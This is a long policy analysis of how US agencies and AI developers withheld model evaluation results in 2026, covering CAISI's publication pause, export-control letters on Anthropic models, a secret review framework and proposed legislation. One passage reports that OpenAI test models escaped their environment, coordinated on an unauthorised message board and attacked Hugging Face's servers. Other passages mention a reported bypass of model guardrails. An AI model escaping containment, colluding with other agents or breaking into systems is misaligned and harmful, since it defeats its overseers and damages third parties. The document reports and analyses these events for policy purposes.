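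Security may not have been the only reason. People familiar with the matter told the *Journal* that some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, which suggests a dispute over who would run the testing. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

The instruction did not require a classification decision. Officials can decide which of an agency's findings to publish, much as a company can, and their decision binds only the agency's staff and others who work for it. A university laboratory that found the same flaws in DeepSeek V4 Pro could still have published them.

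Someone could argue that the pause conflicted with NSDD-189, since CAISI's tests were federally funded and the directive covers laboratories as well as universities. But testing a commercial product may not count as fundamental research, and federal laboratories have long reviewed what their own scientists release. The directive would also be hard to enforce here, since the White House was behind the pause.

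The pause probably made little difference under export law, because most scores and conclusions contain no technology that would need a licence.

On 26 June, Budd wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. He accepted that the NSA had expertise CAISI lacked and that foreign governments might steal or sabotage American AI. He asked the administration to let the two agencies work together and, "to the extent possible", to let CAISI publish. He argued that open findings help later researchers and the companies that build models and benchmarks.

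Budd also read the order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share assessments. The text lets the director decide which models are covered, but leaves sharing to the agencies that run the process. That could give NIST, CAISI's parent agency, some influence, because the order requires those agencies to consult it.

Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* went further than Budd and described CAISI's work as "being censored". It argues that CAISI and NIST are civilian bodies whose job is to serve the public. That is a good reason for them to publish, but the word "censored" obscures the fact that the administration withheld its own office's findings and did not stop anyone else from reporting theirs.

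### The letter on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic at first limited its Mythos model to selected organisations, which used it to look for weaknesses in software. In the week of 9 June, Anthropic released a public version with additional guardrails. According to press reports summarised by Mayer Brown, an American company soon told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the guardrails. The method reportedly gave users the model's full hacking abilities, including finding unknown software flaws and writing working code to exploit them.

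This finding was an evaluation result, and the company took it to the government privately. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the concerns. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, declined to confirm this to a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members asked who had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. CAISI had just lost permission to publish, so outsiders could not read what it had found.

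On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter. It required a licence for any export or transfer of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), from a lawsuit described below, says the company had ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

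Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is section 744.22 of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the second provision is tied to particular countries, and the letter applied it to foreigners from every country, which the firm calls unprecedented. Read that way, the provision would have required Anthropic to get a licence before letting someone in Canada ask Fable 5 about a tax return.

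### Whether using a model is an export

The letter also assumed that letting a foreigner use a model counts as exporting or releasing it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why that is doubtful. A user sends a question over the internet and receives an answer, but never sees the source code or the model's weights, which stay on the company's computers. BIS said in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

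BIS had also issued three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of software as outside export control if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that all three were still on the bureau's website, and that a bill in Congress would give BIS power over remote access. The bill suggests that BIS lacks this power now, but it is weaker evidence than the opinions because Congress sometimes passes a law just to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have.

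The government's best answer is distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers to a very large number of questions. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. If enough answers can reproduce much of what a model can do, giving someone access to the model starts to resemble transferring it. Harvard Law Review replies that engineers can also work backwards from object code to source code, yet the EAR still leave object code out of the deemed export rule. This comparison supports the case for foreign users inside the United States more than for those abroad, because sending controlled object code to another country can be an export. For users abroad, the advisory opinions are the stronger argument.

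Lutnick could have argued instead that particular answers, such as a working attack on a listed system, were controlled technology. But the letter named the two models and did not mention their answers. The EAR usually define technology as information necessary for developing or making an item, and the letter did not identify any controlled item for which the models were necessary in this way.

Anthropic might also have had a defence under the rule on published information, which Harvard Law Review describes as plausible because so many people could use the model. That defence seems weaker than the argument about access, since the public could use Fable 5 but not obtain a copy.

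Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the letter exceeded the government's statutory authority. Commerce removed the restrictions a week later, so the court may never have to decide the question.

### Partial authorisation and withdrawal

Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the approved users were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained restricted. On the same day another developer, evidently OpenAI, said it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI limited its release by agreement and appears to have received no licensing letter.

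BIS lifted all export controls on both models on 30 June, according to Protect Democracy. S&P Global calls the reversal partial, but Miller also reported at the time that Commerce had lifted the restrictions.

Anthropic did not deny that the government should be able to block an unsafe release, but it wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts", and said the letter did not meet that standard. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of writing rules that apply to everyone.

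Kessler told the committee that is-informed letters, unlike licence applications, do not need sign-off from other departments. He did not think more regulation meant more security. He also said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order. A developer would have to take that warning seriously when deciding whether to join the voluntary framework and whether to accept its secrecy terms.

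### What the letter meant for evaluators

Neither Mayer Brown nor Harvard Law Review describes an exception for safety testing. As the letter was worded, Anthropic would have needed a licence to give either model to a government tester in London or to a Canadian working for a laboratory in Boston. The shutdown affected American evaluators too, because ordinary access ended for everyone.

Nationality mattered more after 26 June. An American organisation on the list of trusted partners could let its foreign staff use Mythos 5, while a foreign institute that was not on the list still needed a licence. The restriction lasted only four days, but a longer one could have stopped the best foreign testers from testing the model that worried the government.

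The letter did not apply to findings people had already made. Suppose a British evaluator finished testing Fable 5 on 11 June. Her scores, notes and transcripts were not copies of the model, so the letter gave her no new reason to withhold them. Existing controls on intrusion software still applied to any working attack code in the transcripts, and her contract with Anthropic might also limit what she could publish.

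However, she could not repeat a test. The most important claim anyone had made about the models was that there was a way around their guardrails, and most outside researchers could not check it while Anthropic kept the models offline.

### A framework that companies could read but not copy

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the order's deadline at the start of August, but the White House did not publish it. An official told reporters that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

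On 4 August officials showed the final text to invited companies. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of that day, it covered only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the government would keep models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and log their access. Because the scheme excluded open models, it would not cover a report like the one on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

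Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that the companies could not scan or photograph the document, and that some later relied on memory. Axios' sources also said the framework had no process for companies to report incidents publicly before releasing a model.

The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that defenders of the secrecy gave two reasons for it, national security and the likelihood that the document would change as the technology developed. National security is a reasonable argument for hiding test questions, since a developer or a foreign government that knew them could prepare for them. It is harder to apply to rules about who attends a test and who may discuss the outcome. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, made this distinction, saying there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. The second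 reason is weak because agencies regularly publish rules and then amend them.

Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported fears that companies outside the meeting would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) could not establish whether any foreign governments would qualify as trusted partners. In September, more than two dozen groups from the left and right used Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask the president to release the text.

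Private evaluators were still publishing. In July, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups that OpenAI had invited in, published their own analysis of about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had taken part in the attack.

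Protect Democracy cites these reports as proof that quick disclosure is possible after a serious incident. They are good evidence of that, but only for cases where the developer agrees to publication. OpenAI could have denied its outside investigators access to the transcripts.

### The records lawsuit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit that opposes authoritarian government, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework's text, the names of the participants, the terms on which they took part, and the legal authority for the scheme. On 1 September it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and BIS. It did not ask for the classified benchmarks or any evaluation results. But the framework is supposed to contain the confidentiality terms for future tests, so the case could show what developers and the government have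 promised to keep secret.

The science office soon released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) found almost all of the substance redacted (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

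The refusal came in a letter of 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list attached to it, which covers 30 records and 60 pages:

- the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security from May, which the government identified as the record on legal authority;
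- 28 messages, 46 pages in all, telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model.

The government claimed three exemptions for the framework. The first protects properly classified information, and the government warned in its letter of "grave damage to national security". This claim is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The government may have classified the document since then. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a record after someone has requested it, if a senior official directs the decision. The government would still have to explain why it had shown company staff a document it considers so dangerous, unless all of them had clearances.

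The government also relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which mainly protects information about cyber threats that companies share with the government. Procedures that officials wrote themselves do not obviously qualify. The third exemption protects internal deliberations, but courts do not usually let an agency use it to hide a policy the agency has already adopted. The exemption can also protect communications with the president, which may be the government's better argument.

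The messages about trusted partners are easier to withhold. The government says it drew the names from confidential customer lists, and the act exempts confidential business information. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims.

### The position in November

CAISI's pause was still in effect five months after it began. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. It had also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

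Critics told the Associated Press they feared officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Members of Congress had been asking since August why the reports had stopped. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

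Some work connected with the centre did become public. On 28 October, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark for the risks of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first from Scale's partnership with the centre. Other people can use a benchmark to run tests, but they cannot learn from it what the government found in its own.

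Later in November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), scheduled for publication on 19 November. The Biden administration had issued the rule in January 2025, and it extended export controls to the weights of certain advanced models. An evaluator abroad could have needed a licence to receive a copy of such a model. The Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and BIS says it never enforced it.

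After the rescission, no general list entry covers model weights, but BIS can still send another is-informed letter. The new rule mostly restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. It requires licences for the chips, so BIS did not have to treat remote use as an export, which it had done in the letter to Anthropic. That restriction is not aimed at evaluation results.

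### Four ways to close a result

The government and the developers used four different means of keeping information from the public in 2026.

| Means | Use in 2026 | Who is bound | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice not to publish | CAISI's reports; the framework in August | The agency's staff | Officials change their minds |
| Classification | The cyber benchmark and threshold; claimed for the framework in October | People who receive the information from the government | The government declassifies it |
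| Contractual secrecy | Tests of unreleased models | Those who signed | The parties agree, or the term expires |
| Export control | Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 to 30 June | Anthropic, as the exporter | Commerce withdraws the requirement |

Only the first is known to have stopped a series of public evaluation reports. Export control did not keep any findings from the public, though it kept people from making new ones. The classified benchmark has presumably produced results that the public will not see, but there is no public record of officials classifying a private evaluator's work. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI also chose to withhold their cryptographic attacks, after consulting the government.

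Someone who finds the same thing independently can usually still publish it. This protects research on open models fairly well, because any competent laboratory can download DeepSeek V4 Pro and repeat CAISI's tests. It protects research on unreleased American models much less, because the developer decides who can test them and on what terms.

More than one of these restrictions can apply to the same result. If the White House allowed the centre to publish again, its staff could quickly resume reports on Chinese open models. For an unreleased American model, they would still have to honour the developer's confidentiality terms and leave out anything from the classified benchmark.

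## Arguments for open and for controlled evaluation results

The White House and the leading developers all kept evaluation results from the public in 2026. Whether they were right depends on how much the results would have helped an attacker and how much everyone else lost by not seeing them.

### The case for openness

Supporters of openness argue that most findings would not help anyone build a weapon, that outsiders can check only what testers publish, and that secrecy would drive away the foreign and academic experts whom testers need.

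The claim about weapons is well supported. Evaluations mostly produce scores, conclusions and test software, which rarely contain instructions for making anything dangerous. Developers have also published alarming conclusions without the details behind them. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed between June and August 2025 that their models often showed more biological expertise than human experts. Readers learned from these disclosures that the danger was growing, without being told how to make a pathogen.

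However, the number of harmless findings is a poor measure of the total risk, because one transcript with a working protocol could do more harm than a thousand scores do good. The claim that many findings are harmless justifies publishing by default after someone has checked each item, but not releasing a whole evaluation unread.

The argument that outsiders should be able to check evaluations is harder to answer. In Tech Policy Press, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy compares AI testing with drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where the government publishes criteria, consults the public or keeps records that courts and journalists can eventually examine. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that under Executive Order 14409 the NSA helps set the standard and also decides which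 models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch errors.

Withholding evaluation results can hurt the government itself, as the June letter on Fable 5 shows. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the evaluation behind the letter "obscure, unclear, and debatable". Officials may have had excellent evidence, but they had published none that would answer the criticism.

Liu proposes a way for third parties to check results without publishing them. The Pentagon would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. They have secure buildings and technical staff, and they do not depend on developers for money. This would probably catch technical mistakes. But the NSA, whose work they would be checking, is part of the Pentagon, so the assessors would be less independent of the NSA than of the developers. A bank choosing between two models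 would also gain little from the check, because it could not see the scores.

Bloomfield and colleagues point to a paper in *Science*, by experts working in the United States, Switzerland and Britain, that exposed weaknesses in the screening of orders for synthetic DNA and helped to fix them. Classified work would normally exclude foreign experts. Many academics would also be reluctant to join a project they could never write about, because they need publications to get jobs and promotions.

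Publishing more would not solve the whole problem, though. A team that releases nearly everything will still withhold a working protocol, and a foreign virologist may still need a licence to read it. It is also unclear how many experts secrecy has driven away. Many scientists do classified work at national laboratories, and METR's researchers accept confidentiality terms. The risk of losing experts is a good reason not to classify whole evaluations, but a weak reason to publish the few most dangerous passages.

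### The case for control

Supporters of control argue that evaluation results show attackers which models can do harm and where safeguards fail. They also argue that pieces of information that are harmless on their own can be harmful when combined, and that tests of unreleased models are more like weapons tests than science.

Some results would clearly help attackers. Evaluators record how easily a user can get around a model's safeguards, and a reader could repeat the method they used. Even Hickok, who opposes much of the June order, accepts that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect.

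Attackers can test any released model, while people who defend computer systems often have to rely on someone else's results. Hickok points out that many security professionals at companies running critical infrastructure will not learn the results of the classified tests. A tester can often help defenders without helping attackers by reporting a flaw to the developer and publishing only after it is fixed. This works less well for open models, because nobody can fix copies that people have already downloaded.

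Intelligence officials worry that individually harmless pieces of information can be dangerous when combined, an idea they call the mosaic theory. One report might identify the laboratory step at which novices usually fail, another might show that a certain model gets them past it, and a third might print the prompts that worked. No single report is a recipe, but an attacker who read all three would know which model to use and what to ask it.

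The mosaic theory has no obvious limit, since any fact could be the missing piece. Capable models also weaken the theory, because an attacker can use one to combine the published papers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill to regulate the most advanced models, sets a sensible limit. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes model outputs that are publicly available elsewhere in a substantially similar form, so a new and dangerous combination of public facts would still count. Testers could apply the same standard by having one reviewer read each new report alongside the earlier ones.

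Some people who want stricter regulation support the comparison with weapons. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November, would treat AI as the United States treats nuclear materials, dangerous pathogens and weapons systems. A company that removes a model's safeguards to see whether the model can plan an attack on a power grid is doing something closer to a weapons test than to ordinary academic research.

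Yet the same proposal would have the government publish its scale of AI hazards within six months and send independent examiners into the companies. It uses the comparison with weapons to argue for supervision, and it leaves much of the process open. Unlike new weapons, many unreleased models soon become public products, and their customers have good reason to want the results. The comparison fits best when a company keeps a model for its own use or tests a version that it will never sell.

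Treating all evaluations as weapons tests could also weaken testers' legal position. If they stopped publishing even their harmless results, they would find it harder to show that scientists ordinarily publish this kind of research, as the exclusion requires.

### Deciding on classification before the work starts

Under NSDD-189, agencies are to decide whether classification is appropriate before they award a grant or contract. An agency that funds evaluations could do this task by task. It might leave tests for deception unclassified and classify a test in which the model tries to attack a copy of a military network. The evaluator would then know, before hiring anyone, which work she could publish and which staff could work on each task.

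For the unclassified tasks, this arrangement is compatible with the exclusion as long as the agency does not demand a right to approve every paper.

People run evaluations because they do not know what a model can do. An agency can classify a task in advance, but it cannot foresee every answer. A routine coding test might produce a working attack on a system the agency had never considered. The agreement should therefore let an authorised official classify such a finding and leave the evaluator free to publish the rest. The official would need to act quickly, because the evaluator could lawfully publish the attack until it was classified.

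Liu's proposal has a legal advantage because scientists at federally funded research centres can accept broader review of their papers without losing the exclusion. Work on the classified benchmark would stay classified.

None of this helps an evaluator who tests a company's model without government funding. Officials generally cannot classify her findings, so the relevant agreement is her contract with the developer.

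### A publication clause for a secured site

More of these contracts are on the way. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An evaluator working at a developer's secured site could ask for a clause like this:

> The Evaluator may publish any results of its work. It will send the Developer a draft 14 days before publication. The Developer may comment on the draft, and may review it only to identify confidential information that the Developer supplied. The Evaluator will remove that information. The model's answers to the Evaluator's tests are not information that the Developer supplied. After 14 days the Evaluator may publish, and the Developer will release from the site any records that the Evaluator needs to publish.

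The clause gives the developer a right to comment but no veto. The word "solely" follows the wording of the regulation that BIS administers. The sentence about the model's answers prevents the developer from arguing that by supplying the model, it also supplied everything the model wrote. The last sentence lets the evaluator take her notes out of the developer's building.

Suppose the developer's lawyer adds "or that the Evaluator obtained at the site" after "confidential information that the Developer supplied". This ordinary-looking addition would let the developer treat every score and transcript as confidential and have them removed, because the evaluator obtained them all at the site. She would no longer be free to publish her results, so the exclusion would not cover them, even if the developer never removed anything.

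The altered clause would also count as a publication restriction under FIU's *Controlled Information & Fundamental Research*, guidance from Florida International University.

Some evaluations have been done under terms about as broad as the altered clause. When METR assessed AI research at Anthropic in October, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which includes nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a company.

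Even the original clause has a weak point, because a developer that provides access but no money may not count as a sponsor with a right to check for its own data. The evaluator could reduce this risk by promising to remove the developer's data herself and limiting the developer to pointing out passages she missed. Her promise would then apply to information she received, and she would remain free to publish her findings.

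She should also read the site's entry rules. If the developer admits only American citizens, the research might lose the exclusion even with a well-drafted publication clause.

### Separate full and public reports

An evaluator can also write a full report for the developer and a shorter one for the public, as METR did for four companies in early 2026. Whether a result omitted from the public report keeps the exclusion depends on why the evaluator omitted it, so she should keep a dated list of what she omitted and why.

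The evaluator has to decide which findings go into the private report. If the developer can move any finding there, it can effectively veto publication.

She might also show the full report to a government agency and ask what is safe to release. To avoid doubt about the exclusion during the review, she should agree in writing with the agency that it is giving advice and that she has not promised to wait for permission.

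Readers of the public report cannot tell whether the missing passages would change its conclusions. The evaluator can help by stating how many passages she removed, what they concerned and whether her conclusions depend on them. A second team could read both the public report and the full one, and say publicly whether the shorter version represents the full one fairly.

The developer should not choose that team. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) complains that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations by companies or vendors they select. "Entirely" is too strong, because CAISI and the British institute have tested models too, but the complaint is fair for most outside testing of unreleased models, where the developer decides who gets access.

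### A licence exception and written guidance

Bloomfield and two fellow lawyers want BIS to create a licence exception for biosecurity evaluations and the State Department to add a matching exemption from the ITAR. Approved organisations could then work with foreign specialists without a separate licence for each disclosure. In return, they might have to screen staff, follow biosecurity rules, keep evaluation records for the government and undergo periodic audits. Companies usually test for chemical, radiological and nuclear dangers at the same time, so the lawyers want the departments to address those too.

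A licence exception would leave the results subject to the EAR rather than restore the exclusion, but the evaluator could share them with the people the exception covered. The exception would therefore be most useful for results that nobody should publish, since the exclusion does the least for those.

The exception's value would depend on which countries it covers. The lawyers suggest that it might cover only people from "specified low-risk jurisdictions". Under the EAR, specialists from Australia Group countries already need few licences, so an exception limited to those countries would add little beyond toxins such as ricin. A Brazilian virologist would benefit only if the list extended beyond the Australia Group. Under the ITAR, even a short list of allies would make a large difference, because the present exemptions exclude information about biological agents.

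Critics could reply that each exception lets more people see a dangerous method. Staff screening and audits would reduce that risk. Favouritism is harder to guard against, since officials would choose which organisations to approve and might hesitate to approve one that had embarrassed them. Published criteria would help. Liu similarly wants NIST to publish the qualifications for the "trusted partners" who get early access to models.

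The exception should also cover only testing. Bloomfield and colleagues note that a company could be liable if its released model gives controlled biological information to foreign users, which gives the company a reason to test the model carefully. Extending the exception to public release would remove that reason. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a different kind of safe harbour, for research on generative AI platforms, which is meant to protect independent researchers and would not replace an export licence.

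Written guidance would be quicker than new rules. Bloomfield and colleagues ask both departments to confirm that genuine biosecurity evaluations serve national security, say which licences suit them and guarantee response times. They also want official confirmation that these evaluations do not breach the EAR's ban on helping weapons programmes. The departments could also explain when a model's answer counts as controlled technology, and BIS could say whether a developer that only provides access is a sponsor.

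Guidance can clarify the regulation but cannot change it, so BIS could not use guidance to make a developer's veto compatible with the exclusion. Officials may also depart from guidance, as Commerce did when it restricted access to Fable 5 despite BIS's advisory opinions on remote use. Evaluators would be safer with a formal rule, but guidance would still be much better than the current lack of it.

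### What Congress has proposed

Congress could require publication. By early December 2026, it had three main proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which had passed. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues. The proposals differ in who would do the testing.

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on 23 July, and Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists model cards, independent audits and incident reports among the bill's requirements. A model card is a developer's description of a model and often includes some test results.

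The July text printed for the U.S. House of Representatives would also require large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess whether a model could cause a catastrophe and how they use the results to decide whether to release it. The framework would not necessarily include the results themselves.

The bill would set stricter rules for handling reports by independent verification organisations. These licensed bodies would assess the largest developers and submit their reports securely to the Commerce Department, under rules that protect trade secrets. The bill also requires redactions to be justified, and the department could set standards for those justifications, which would make it harder for a developer to remove an embarrassing result by calling it confidential. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues describe her version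 as the least prescriptive of the three.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model and would rely on independent verification organisations. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release from Jacobs' office, promises "increased transparency" but does not specify whether the evaluators' findings would be public.

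In this debate, "transparency" often means publishing a safety framework, which a company can do while keeping most of its evaluation results private. LawAI, a legal research institute, explains that the term had this meaning in the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, which would have made companies publish their frameworks. The state laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois also centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

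A duty to publish results would do more to keep them outside export control. A developer could hardly enforce a contractual veto over a report that the law required the evaluator to publish, so the evaluator would remain free to release it. The duty would also bind government testers. If the SAFE AI Act placed federal evaluators in companies but did not require them to publish, officials could tell them to stop issuing public reports, as they did at CAISI.

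Companies that have to publish bad results may not look as hard for them. Congress could limit this by requiring a minimum set of tests, or by having someone other than the developer run them. It would also need to let evaluators leave out dangerous details, such as instructions that would help someone make a weapon. A workable duty to publish might still cover scores, conclusions, a description of the method and an account of anything withheld.

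Even a good law would take time to come into effect. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the Act's biggest problem.

### Findings that no summary can protect

Some findings are so specific that any honest public account reveals them. For example, a model might discover a simple way around the laboratory step that defeats most novices trying to grow a certain virus. If the evaluator reports that the model solved that step, other experts will know where to look and may find the same solution within days. Reporting only that the model "performed well on some laboratory tasks" avoids this risk but hides the fact that one of the main obstacles to making a weapon is gone.

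Announcing a result can reveal sensitive information even when the methods are withheld. When Ron Fouchier announced at a conference that his altered flu virus could spread through the air between ferrets, other virologists learned that this was possible before they had read his methods. In the *Progressive* case, the secret was largely an idea, which a letter in another newspaper could convey. Anthropic and OpenAI faced the same problem with their cryptographic attacks, since if they named an affected cipher, every capable laboratory would know which one to attack with its own models.

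A good contract does not solve this, because the evaluator is already free to publish the finding and has decided that she shouldn't. A licence exception would help her consult the right people, but it would not give the public any information.

Researchers can usually publish a software flaw once the manufacturer has repaired it. Weak cryptography takes longer to replace, but researchers can eventually publish its flaws too. A method of making a pathogen may have no equivalent repair, so publishing it could remain dangerous for decades.

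In the meantime, she can say publicly that the model crossed her danger threshold and that she is withholding the reason. She can also say who has examined the evidence and when she will reconsider. Readers would have to take the conclusion partly on trust. They would have more reason to trust it if a second laboratory tested the model separately and reached the same conclusion, but if the model is unreleased, the developer would have to give that laboratory access.
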